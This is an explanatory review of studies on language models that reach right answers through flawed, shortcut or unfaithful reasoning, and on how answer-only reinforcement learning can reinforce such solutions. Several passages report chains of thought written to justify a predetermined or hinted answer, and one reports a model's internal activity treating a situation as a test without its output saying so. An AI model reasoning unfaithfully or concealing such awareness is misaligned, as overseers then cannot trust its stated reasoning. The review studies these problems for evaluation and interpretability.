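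The readers could ignore small errors that did not affect the answer, which should make the share of flawed solutions lower than in a strict count. But they did not always ignore them. They marked one solution as flawed in which the model gave ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.31758 instead of 3.84732, although the solution needed only the whole-number part, which is 3 either way.

### Six kinds of flaw

Mang and colleagues studied how flawed solutions reach the right answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by rewarding correct answers, then recruited four PhD students to read its solutions to 170 competition problems, four per problem. The students could add to a list of flaws that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted, and the final list has six kinds.

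| Kind of flaw | What the model does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x, for example, without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests a few cases and declares a rule for all of them | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Jumps to the right result without a valid derivation | 21 |
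| Unverified assumptions | Assumes, for example, that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be right | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that does not affect the answer | 15 |

The earlier example of x = −5, where only the absolute value mattered, is a case of outcome irrelevance. In an example of numerical coincidence, the model calculates a probability of 9/20 when the correct value is 7/22. The question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 for both fractions.

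In more than half of the cases (73 of 131), the model left a condition unchecked, drew a rule from a few examples, or assumed something without proving it. These are gaps in the argument, but everything the model wrote may still be true. A strict examiner would deduct marks for them, but a physicist or an engineer might not.

The students also judged a second version of the same model, which Mang and colleagues had trained with rewards for sound reasoning. The two versions together gave these results:

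| Benchmark | Correct answers read | Flawed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 44 | 14% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 | 45% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 | 41% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 | 53% |

The share of correct answers that rested on faulty steps was slightly higher on the AMC than on the AIME, even though the AMC is the easier competition, from which students qualify for the AIME. The difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only 71 correct answers on the AIME. Otherwise the share rose with difficulty, as Wang and colleagues also found.

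Mang and colleagues then tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions, giving each model one attempt per question, and people again judged the solutions. GPT-5 gave 29 correct answers, 4 of which had flawed solutions (14%). The figures were 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (30%), 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet (42%), and 12 of 25 for o4-mini (48%).

These percentages come from questions chosen because a small Qwen model had reached the right answer only through flawed reasoning, so they don't estimate how often the four models' correct answers are flawed in general. The small model had answered each question correctly at least once in 32 attempts, and every one of those correct answers was flawed. On these questions, a bad route to the answer was easier to find than a good one, so a high flawed share was likely for other models too.

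The standard was also strict. In a geometry question about two rectangles, all four models failed to consider the different orders in which four points could lie on a line. In another question, GPT-5 simplified an equation without accounting for a possible zero denominator. The solutions by o4-mini were often so brief that the judges had trouble following them, which may have raised its share of correct answers judged to be flawed. The results show that the best models of the time still reached some correct answers through faulty steps, but the differences between the models rest on very few answers.

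### Models from 2026 on hard physics questions

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once. They gave 154 correct answers in 237 attempts, and 24 of those correct answers (16%) contained at least one false step.

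The researchers tried to exclude lucky guesses and bad answer keys. They dropped multiple-choice questions and questions that only required recalling a fact. Of the 99 questions they examined closely, 16 had an official answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. They corrected the answers to the ones they kept. Otherwise, a model that reproduced a wrong official answer would have counted as correct.

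Judging the steps was harder. Physicists read 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237, so GPT-5.5 helped to judge its own work. The human and AI verdicts on whether a solution contained an error agreed 79% of the time. The lead author settled the disagreements without knowing which verdict came from which side. He decided 16 of the 24 cases judged to have a correct answer but faulty steps, so the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

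The 16% is far below the 51.8% that Zheng and colleagues found on their hardest problems two years earlier. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but the two figures cannot establish this because the studies differed in subject, questions and rules for counting flaws. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false statement, even one that the model later corrected or never used, but they did not count a plausible claim merely because the model had failed to justify it. Under that rule, many of the 73 gaps in Mang and colleagues' data would not have counted as flaws.

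Of the 237 solutions, 107 contained an error, and 24 of those (22%) still had the right answer. That 22% is the chance that a flawed derivation reaches the right answer, one of the two quantities that determine the flawed share. It is high here because many of the errors were harmless.

### Shortcuts in mathematics, physics and chemistry

A solution can also be unsatisfactory without containing a false step. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts, in which a model guesses, searches for or recalls an answer instead of deriving it. In one chemistry question, a model had to identify a thallium salt from data that included its metal content, 81% by mass. The model recalled thallium sulphate and checked that its metal content matched. It never calculated the metal content of thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled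 them out. Every statement was true, but the model had not shown that its answer was the only possible one.

Ren and colleagues tested 11 models on competition problems and on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Among correct answers, the share that came from a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model that they included as a weak reference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both at about 21%. (The researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen3.7-Max was at 17.8%.)

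Shortcuts became more common as questions became harder. The next table gives their share of all solutions, including those with wrong answers.

| Subject | Textbook problems | Competition problems | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.5% | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| Physics | 2.0% | 15.9% | 26.9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9% | 32.5% | 39.4% |

The form of the answer seems to matter as well as the difficulty of the question. On PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark whose answers are formulas, 16% of solutions were shortcuts, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A model can try whole numbers or compound names until one fits, but it can hardly do this with a long formula. Ren and colleagues suggest this explanation only tentatively, since the benchmarks differ in other ways.

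The shortcut rates can include valid solutions, so they don't measure how often solutions are flawed. One of Ren and colleagues' main examples asks for six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, searched for primes nearby and multiplied them until the product matched. The researchers call this a shortcut because the question was supposed to test number theory. But a whole number can be split into primes in only one way, so a matching product proves that the answer is right. Most readers looking for invalid steps would accept this solution.

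When Ren and colleagues ran an automatic step checker on 226 correct solutions, the two standards often gave different results. The checker found no false step in 15% of the shortcuts, but it flagged a step in 53% of the solutions that were not shortcuts.

The rates also depend on the accuracy of the judge, a panel of three language models. In a test on 300 solutions labelled by PhD-level experts, the panel agreed with the experts about 75% of the time. Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts had identified, but this is doubtful because it also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts had accepted. If 10 of 100 solutions were really shortcuts, a panel with those error rates would catch about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 15 of the other 90, giving a rate of 21%. It would undercount only if shortcuts made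 up more than about 30% of solutions. False alarms must be much rarer on easy questions, where the panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions, but the rates for the better models on hard questions could be too high.

The rates are also hard to compare between models, because the three models on the judging panel, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did not judge their own solutions. Their solutions therefore had only two judges, who both had to agree, while for the other eight models two votes out of three were enough. This lowers the panel members' rates and may partly explain Gemini's 8.2%.

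### Other languages

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, tested whether a model's steps support its answer as well in other languages as in English. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions on history, politics and world facts in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. They then removed the final answer from each response, translated the rest into English where necessary, and had one of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, decide which option the steps supported. They counted the steps as failing to support the answer if Llama 4 Scout chose a different option or could not decide.

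This happened in 0.9 to 3.1% of all English responses, right or wrong, depending on the model, and in 8.5 to 13.3% of Korean ones. It was more common when the answer was wrong. With those cases excluded, the rate for correct answers was roughly 0.6 to 2% in English and 6 to 9% in Korean. The models' accuracy differed much less between the languages, at 87–89% in English and 77–82% in Korean, so comparing scores alone would have hidden most of the difference.

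Some of the gap may come from the method. Translation errors can make sound steps look unsupported, and the researchers report a native speaker's check only for Spanish, which found errors in 2 of 30 translations. The judge was also weak, and it had written some of the responses it judged. In the 24 test cases on which two human annotators agreed, it chose their option only 62.5% of the time. The ranking of the languages is more believable than the exact percentages.

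These rates look much lower than those for mathematics, but they measure something different, because a response passes if its steps support the stated answer, even if some steps are false.

### How much of this is cancellation?

None of these studies reports how often errors cancelled, and a search found no direct counts elsewhere. The share of correct answers with flawed steps is therefore only an upper limit on cancellation, and it includes only the flaws that the judges noticed.

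Errors truly cancel in the following example. How many whole numbers from 10 to 50, including both ends, are not multiples of 7? There are 41 numbers, and six of them (14, 21, 28, 35, 42 and 49) are multiples of 7, so the answer is 35. Suppose a model subtracts 10 from 50 and gets 40 numbers. It then divides 40 by 7, gets about 5.7, and rounds down to five multiples. Both counts are one too low, so its answer, 40 − 5 = 35, is still correct.

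| What is corrected | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 − 5 | 35 |
| Only the count of numbers | 41 − 5 | 36 |
| Only the count of multiples | 40 − 6 | 34 |
| Both | 41 − 6 | 35 |

Both counts are one too low, so the errors happen to cancel when the model subtracts one count from the other. If the range ended at 48 instead of 50, the same method would give 38 − 5 = 33, but the right answer would be 34. The model's count of multiples would then be correct, leaving only the error in the other count.

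The existing categories do not separate errors that cancel from other errors. Wang and colleagues mention that a calculation error may be "potentially offset by other errors", but they count it with all other calculation errors. Mang and colleagues list six kinds, none of them specific to errors that cancel. Their instructions for an automatic judge do mention "double errors canceling out", as one form of outcome irrelevance. That placement is odd, because correcting an irrelevant error does not change the answer. Mang and colleagues do not report whether the students used the same wording. If they did, some of the 15 cases of outcome irrelevance could be cancellations.

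Some of the 22 numerical coincidences could also be cancelling errors. In the probability example, the numerator of 9/20 is 2 too high and the denominator is 2 too low, so the errors cancel when the two are added. Correcting only the numerator would change the answer from 29 to 27. But both wrong numbers came from the same invalid reasoning, so anyone who found the fault would correct both. This could be described as two errors that cancel or as one invalid method that happened to give the right answer. Even if every case of both kinds were a cancellation, they would make up 37 of the 131 flaws, or 28%.

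The physics study gives a tighter limit, because Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 flawed correct solutions by the part that the error played:

- In 8, the model corrected the error or made it in a line of reasoning that it abandoned.
- In 7, the error was in a side remark.
- In 7, the model made a numerical or algebraic error that did not change the answer.
- In 2, the argument for the answer itself failed.

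An error cannot cancel another if the model corrected it or did not use it to reach the answer. Excluding such errors leaves 9 of the 154 correct answers, or 6%, in which errors could have cancelled. If the seven numerical and algebraic errors would have been harmless on their own, only two such answers remain.

Neither of those two cases is clearly a cancellation. One question asked which property of a violin changes when the player fits a mute to the bridge, and whether it rises or falls. The model answered "down" because the vibrations become weaker. The property was a resonance frequency, which does fall, but because the mute adds mass. The model made one error and guessed the direction correctly by luck. The other question asked how many of a physical system's characteristic values lie below 14. The model wrongly concluded that two of them were identical, and it also used a wrong frequency.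 Its count was still right, since the true values are about 11.79 and 11.85. This seems to be because the count needed only rough estimates of the values, not because one error made up for the other.

The 6% is only a rough upper limit, because the judges recorded only the first false step in each solution. A harmless early error could hide a pair of cancelling errors later. In the counting example, the judges would have recorded the 40 and had no need to look for the second error.

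*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a larger count. Two annotators would read each of 2,400 responses and record the earliest invalid step, whether the model recovered from it, and whether the steps support the answer. (The sample size is based on a guess that 10% of responses are correct but badly reasoned.) This would separate errors that the model corrected from those it did not, but it would not identify errors that cancel, because the plan does not include recording any later errors.

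## Language models: whether the written steps produced the answer

Suppose a shop has four boxes of 12 pens and 10 loose pens, and a language model has to work out the total. It writes that the boxes hold 46 pens and that the loose ones bring the total to 58. The boxes actually hold 48, but 58 is the right total. This looks like two errors that cancel, yet the same words could have come about in four ways:

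- Offsetting errors: the model used the 46 and misread the 10 loose pens as 12.
- Silent correction: the model wrote 46 but then calculated with 48, without mentioning the slip.
- Recall: the model met the problem during training and remembered the 58.
- Justification: the model arrived at 58 before writing anything, and then wrote steps that seem to lead there.

Errors cancel only if the model misread the loose pens. In the other cases the answer did not depend on the written 46, so there was nothing to offset. The written steps are identical in every case, so reading them more carefully does not show which one occurred. Researchers have instead asked models for answers without steps, inserted errors into the steps, and measured the activity inside the model.

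### Answers without any steps

Mang and colleagues made their small model, Qwen3-4B, give only a final answer, and collected its 64 leading candidates for each problem. The right answer was among them for 33 to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had earlier jumped to the right result in a "miracle step", and 63% for those where its earlier work had other kinds of flaw.

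Blind guessing cannot explain this, because with a thousand possible answers on the AIME, 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The competition problems were also hard for the model, which solved fewer than 20% of them at the first attempt even when it wrote out its steps. Mang and colleagues conclude that memorised answers are probably a significant part of the explanation.

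The experiment is better evidence that the model could reach the answer than that it remembered it. One AIME problem concerns a triangle inside a circle of radius 13, and its answer is 468. Of the 13 candidate answers from the model that Mang and colleagues print, 12 are multiples of 13. This looks more like a rough calculation with a number from the question than like memory. The gap between 83% and 63% is also uncertain, because the researchers found only 21 miracle steps.

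A model that remembers an answer can also appear to have silently corrected an error in its written steps. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a search for traces in which a model makes an error and later corrects it without saying so. The only examples found were on questions the model had probably seen in training. Changing the numbers in a question would help distinguish recall from silent correction, because the remembered answer would then be wrong, while a model that silently corrects its errors should still get the right answer.

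On average, though, the written steps contribute to the answer. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut off the traces of five open models at every tenth of their length and made the models answer immediately. The models were answering GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each.

| What the model had before answering | Effect on accuracy |
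|---|---|
| No steps | 31–42% correct |
| Its full trace | 49–73% correct |
| Random text of the same length | Little change |
| A trace from another question | Little change, or worse |
| Its own trace with the words shuffled | Up to 11 points better than no steps |

Most of the gain therefore came from the content of the steps, not from their length or style. But the models also got about a third of the questions right without any steps, partly by guessing. When a model writes steps for one of these questions and gives the same right answer, a false step may not have affected that answer.

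Models can write steps to fit an answer. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), researchers gave models a wrong answer and asked for the reasoning of a student who might have reached it. Sometimes a model solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step to reach the wrong answer. In one case, a model derived 18 and then altered the calculation to get 36.

A hint can have the same effect without any instruction to justify it. For *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), researchers added a sentence to each question in which the user suggested the right answer but said they were not sure. They kept the traces where the model had been wrong without the hint, was right with it, and never mentioned it. A reader would take such a trace for an independent solution. (The hint may sometimes have helped the model find a valid derivation, so not every one of these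 traces is an empty justification.)

### Planting errors in the steps

When researchers plant an error in a model's written steps, they know which step is wrong and what answer it should lead to. If the model still reaches the right answer, it is unlikely to have made a second mistake that happened to cancel the first. If it also doesn't mention a correction, this suggests that it corrected the error without writing that down or recalled the answer.

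Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, ran an early version of this experiment on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. For each model, they took 300 correct solutions to simple word problems from each of four collections. They changed one number in each solution and let the model continue, after checking by hand that the change would make the final answer wrong if the model carried it forward. People then sorted the cases where the model still reached the right answer by whether it pointed out the error.

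The models made both open and silent recoveries. All three recovered more often when the researchers had added 101 to a number than when they had added 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 pointed out the mistake more often and made fewer silent recoveries, while the other two models made more silent recoveries. GPT-4 recovered most often when the planted error contradicted a number earlier in the text, because it could copy the earlier number. It recovered least often when the wrong number appeared twice. The position of the error affected silent recoveries less than open ones, and Yee and colleagues concluded from this that the two have different mechanisms.

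Small models can be much worse at recovering from a planted error. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, gave Qwen3-4B an opening step with one subtle mistake on each of 100 competition problems. One opening inverted the formula for the interior angle of a regular polygon, which would make each angle of a heptagon 252°. The model solved 20% of these problems, and two versions with further training solved 19% and 24%. Both trained versions solved 41% of problems without a planted error. Chance could explain the differences among the three scores on flawed openings, but not the drop from 41%. When a planted error spoils the answer, the model was probably using the written steps, as it must for errors in those steps to cancel.

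Larger models trained to reason at length recover from altered reasoning almost every time. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open models by altering their reasoning traces and having each model continue from its own altered trace. The seven kinds of alteration included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The researchers made each kind of alteration at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the trace, and sampled eight continuations. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight reached the right answer. Most models scored close to perfect, although the smallest did worse and early alterations did more damage. Two models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps with reasoning between them.

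These results do not contradict those of Amjith and colleagues. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, whereas Qwen3-4B failed most of its problems even without a planted error and also had to recover from the first step.

The recoveries were usually visible in the text. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share jumped after an alteration, with the doubt often beginning with "Wait", and returned to normal within about five sentences. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote 9 to 32% more than in their original traces, and the ninth wrote almost five times as much. When the researchers instead paraphrased a trace without its hedging, doubt fell to about half its usual level and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other alteration. This suggests that modern reasoning models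 mostly correct planted errors openly, which is not cancellation. However, the average level of doubt does not show how many recoveries were silent.

A model may also be better at noticing planted errors than its own. A different model wrote the wrong steps, and the models being tested sometimes responded with "Wait" even to that model's correct steps before accepting them, so some of the doubt was a reaction to unfamiliar writing. Artificial faults in software also behaved differently from real ones. Recovery rates from planted errors are therefore a poor guide to how often models silently correct their own errors.

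### What a model's internal activity reveals

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers at each layer. If these numbers differ between good and bad traces, a simple classifier can learn to tell the traces apart using only the numbers.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier on 100 mathematics problems. For the model Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 0.95 on 200 new problems. The score is the probability that the classifier rates a random wrong trace as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For four other models, the scores on new problems were between 0.72 and 0.85. After only the first step, the classifier scored 0.79 for Qwen2.5-3B, while a classifier based on the words of that step scored 0.59. The model's own confidence ratings were almost as high for its wrong traces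 (4.55 out of 5) as for its right ones (4.87).

Yuan and colleagues describe this as the model detecting its own errors, but they do not think the signal causes the errors or can be used to correct them. They tried four ways of using it:

- Pushing the model's activity away from the pattern associated with errors raised accuracy by four percentage points at most.
- Choosing the least suspect of 12 attempts gave 62% accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer.
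- Asking the model to try again when the classifier raised an alarm did not help.
- Copying activity from a correct trace into a new attempt made the output worse, and one version reduced accuracy to zero.

They therefore call the signal "diagnostic, not causal" and compare it to a thermometer, which measures a fever but cannot cure it. Failed interventions are weak evidence about causes, because a crude change can ruin a model's output whether or not the signal affects the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), copying activity sometimes succeeded. Researchers copied the activity at one point in a written trace into a run where the model had to answer at once. This produced the right answer for 17% of the points tested in one model and 28% in another. The activity at those points carried information that could determine the answer.

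The classifier has a more basic limitation for detecting compensating errors, because Yuan and colleagues labelled a trace as correct if its final answer was correct. Flawed solutions with correct answers therefore counted as good examples in training, and a classifier that learned these labels perfectly would approve every pair of errors that cancelled. The headline accuracy of 0.95 is also uncertain, since a smaller test of complete traces from Qwen2.5-3B gave 0.80.

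Much of the signal may also be visible in the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a classifier on the internal activity of two newer Qwen models and compared it with one that used only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked. The classifier trained on internal activity scored 0.81, and the one that used text scored 0.77 to 0.78. The researchers also tried to locate the step after which a failing trace could no longer recover, but no single classifier did better than a rule that predicted a late step from the trace's length alone.

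*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) warns that a similar classifier may partly detect memorised answers, because the MATH benchmark problems were public before the models were trained. Yuan and colleagues also used problems from this benchmark.

Researchers are also trying to translate internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe internal activity in English and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. This method might show whether a model was working with 48 when it wrote 46. But the training rewards descriptions for how well the activity can be reconstructed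 from them, not directly for accuracy, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The better a model is at this, the less a reader can infer from a wrong written step about how the model reached its answer. Anthropic already uses translations of internal activity to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The translations can provide evidence that a model silently corrected an error, but they cannot yet confirm it.

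### Repairing one error at a time

A more direct test is a single repair, which should spoil the answer if two errors truly cancel. Researchers would start with a correct answer, have experts mark every error in the trace, correct one of them, delete the text that follows, and let the model continue. In the pen example, the possible results are:

| What is corrected | Answer if the errors cancel | Answer if the model never used the 46 |
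|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 58 |
| Only the pens in boxes (48) | 60 | 58 |
| Only the loose pens (10) | 56 | 58 |
| Both | 58 | 58 |

The first row matters because the model may not give the same answer twice. Researchers would have to sample many continuations from both the original and the repaired trace and compare how often each reaches the right answer. Subhnil and colleagues sampled continuations this way at successive points in wrong traces. Researchers would also need a version that rewords the faulty step without correcting it, since rewording alone can change a model's accuracy.

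A drawback of letting the model continue freely is that it may not repeat the second error. Suppose it misreads the loose pens in 90% of continuations. Replacing 46 with the correct 48 then lowers accuracy from 90% to 10%. But if it misreads them in only 30% of continuations, the same repair raises accuracy from 30% to 70%, and the test would wrongly suggest that the errors in the original trace had not cancelled.

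To avoid this, researchers can keep the later steps as the model wrote them and recalculate the result with the corrected number. If the trace goes on to add "12 loose pens", the recalculated total is 60, whatever the model would do on another attempt. This shows that the written errors offset each other, but not that the model used them. To test whether it did, researchers could replace the 46 with another wrong number, such as 40, and see whether the model's answer falls too. Convincing evidence of cancellation needs both results.

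No published study appears to have run this test in full. The closest procedure is in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), where researchers told a model which step was wrong, had it write a different one, and let it redo the rest of the solution. The new step was not necessarily right, so if a correct answer became wrong, that would not prove that two errors had cancelled. In *InT* (2026), a model finds the first serious error that a solution never recovers from and proposes a replacement step. This could automate the repairs, but a second error would still have to be found separately.

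Existing collections of marked traces help little because they usually record only the first error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) explains why later steps are hard to judge. A calculation can be correct in itself but use a wrong number from an earlier step, so it is unclear whether to mark it right or wrong. The researchers avoided this problem by discarding everything after the first error, including any later error that might have offset it.

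A small first trial could use the nine correct answers in the study by Yeadon and colleagues that might involve a cancellation. Physicists could read each solution to the end, mark any later errors, and repair them one at a time.

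## Training on final answers: whether flawed solutions are reinforced

Developers also use final answers to train language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the answer key, and training makes the solutions with right answers more likely. The program does not check the steps, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps gets the same reward as a sound one. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does.

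### How the reward works

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a common version of this method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward r of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. Scores further from zero have a larger effect.

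Suppose a model makes eight attempts. Three are sound and correct, one is flawed but correct, and four are flawed and wrong. The mean and standard deviation of their rewards are both 0.5, so every correct attempt scores +1 and every wrong one scores −1. The flawed correct solution is reinforced as much as the sound ones, but the five flawed attempts average −0.6, so training on this group favours sound reasoning overall.

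Now suppose all eight attempts are flawed and one reaches the right answer. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the lucky attempt scores about +2.65 and the others −0.38. Training then reinforces only a flawed solution, and does so strongly because the reward for a rare success is far above the group average. If all eight answers are right, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the group, however many of the solutions are flawed.

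The same arithmetic can discourage correcting only one of two errors that cancel. In the earlier counting problem, two counts that were each one too low still gave the right answer, 35. If six of eight attempts make both errors and the other two correct only one, the six each score +0.58 and the two each score −1.73. An attempt that corrected both errors would score no higher than one that corrected neither, because both reach 35.

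Training on many different problems makes flawed solutions less likely to be reinforced, because errors that cancel by accident on one problem will usually give wrong answers on others. It does not help against a faulty method that always gives the right answer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that learn to write code. Random grading mistakes average out, and training tolerates an error rate of up to 15% with little loss. But a weak test that accepts a particular wrong program will accept it every time, so the model keeps getting rewarded for it.

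### The argument that sound reasoning wins

Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding final answers usually encourages sound reasoning, because sound reasoning is likelier to reach the right answer. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound attempt gets the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. In a large group with standard deviation σ, the average scores are

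$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If sound attempts reach the correct answer more often than flawed ones do (α > β), sound attempts score above zero on average and flawed ones below. In the first group of eight, where p = 3/8, α = 1, β = 1/5 and σ = 1/2, the average scores are +1 for sound attempts and −0.6 for flawed ones. The model should then reason soundly more often in the next round.

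This argument is weakest on the problems hardest for the model. When p is zero, as in the second group, flawed attempts average zero, and training only shifts the model towards the flawed solutions that happen to succeed. Wen and colleagues also concede that α may not exceed β if the model has picked up biases or false beliefs that lead to right answers.

CoT-Pass@K was a response to a finding by Yue and colleagues about Pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. They found that trained models do better with one attempt, but untrained models often overtake them with many. They concluded that the training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) goes further, arguing that training can steer a model away from rare correct solutions.

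Wen and colleagues reply that many attempts also give the untrained model many chances to guess. On the AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. CoT-Pass@K therefore counts a problem as solved only if at least one of the K attempts has both a right answer and sound steps. In the first group of eight, a random pair of attempts includes a right answer 79% of the time, but one with sound steps only 64% of the time.

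One study compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version further trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. On Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts reaches the right answer, the base model caught up as K increased. On CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct, the further-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which came out too late to be in the base model's training data. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva, which has many physics problems.

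A small language model judged the steps, and its mistakes matter more as K grows. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of flawed solutions, and a model writes 20 flawed solutions that reach the correct answer to a problem, the judge has an 88% chance of accepting at least one. Wen and colleagues had the judge check each solution several times, and they inspected problems where it had rejected every solution with a correct answer. Those inspections could reveal sound solutions that the judge had wrongly rejected, but not flawed ones that it had accepted.

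### How many flaws survive training

Many flaws survived even in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. After 400 training steps, the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time, but for the median question only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning. Because almost no wrong answers remained, the reward could no longer discourage the flawed reasoning behind the other 30%.

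In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar share when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. About 30% of the model's correct solutions were flawed at every stage of training, while its accuracy rose steadily. This implies that the model became better at reaching right answers through flawed reasoning. Suppose its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% and sound reasoning always gave the right answer. Out of 100 attempts, 72 would have been flawed at first, and 12 of those would have reached the right answer. Later, 44 would have been flawed, and 24 of those would have reached it. The chance that a flawed attempt succeeds, β, would have risen from 17% to 55%, whereas Wen and colleagues expect it to fall.

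Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, report a more favourable result for the same model. The share of its solutions with correct answers that were flawed fell from 26% to 8% after ordinary training on final answers. The problems, judges and training data all differed from those Ding and colleagues used, so it is hard to say why the results disagree.

Mang and colleagues trained a small model on final answers and gave it 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. Its verified score, which requires sound steps as well as a right answer, was 26.7%. Its standard score, which requires only a right answer, was 31.2 percentage points higher.

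In one geometry problem, a model had to undo six applications of a transformation. It counted the transformation's three parts as three separate applications, so it undid the whole transformation only twice. The answer was still right because applying this transformation twice returns every point to where it started. A reward based on the final answer reinforces this mistake.

The two groups mostly answer different questions. Wen and colleagues show that the trained model reasons better than the untrained one, while Mang and colleagues show how much bad reasoning remains after training. Mang and colleagues also trained with a different method, PPO, which compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average, so the arithmetic above does not apply exactly.

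*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports Wen and colleagues with an argument about long solutions. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it does so 67% of the time. Training that only sharpens existing skills can therefore let a model solve new problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that the training changes a model's outputs but does not reshape how it represents arithmetic errors internally, which could be true even if the argument about long solutions is right.

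Training can also improve the answers without making them depend more on the written steps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and similar tasks. They measured how much the model's answer depended on its steps by cutting the steps short. This dependence decreased on 19 tasks, and on 17 it became harder for a second model to work out the answer from the steps alone. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without any steps did about as well. Showing the model as few as 64 worked solutions before this training raised both measures considerably on eight such tasks.

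### Rewarding the steps

The obvious remedy is to reward good steps as well as right answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, and it used grade-school problems. In each row of the table, a second model chose the best of 96 attempts.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
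|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then rewards for final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
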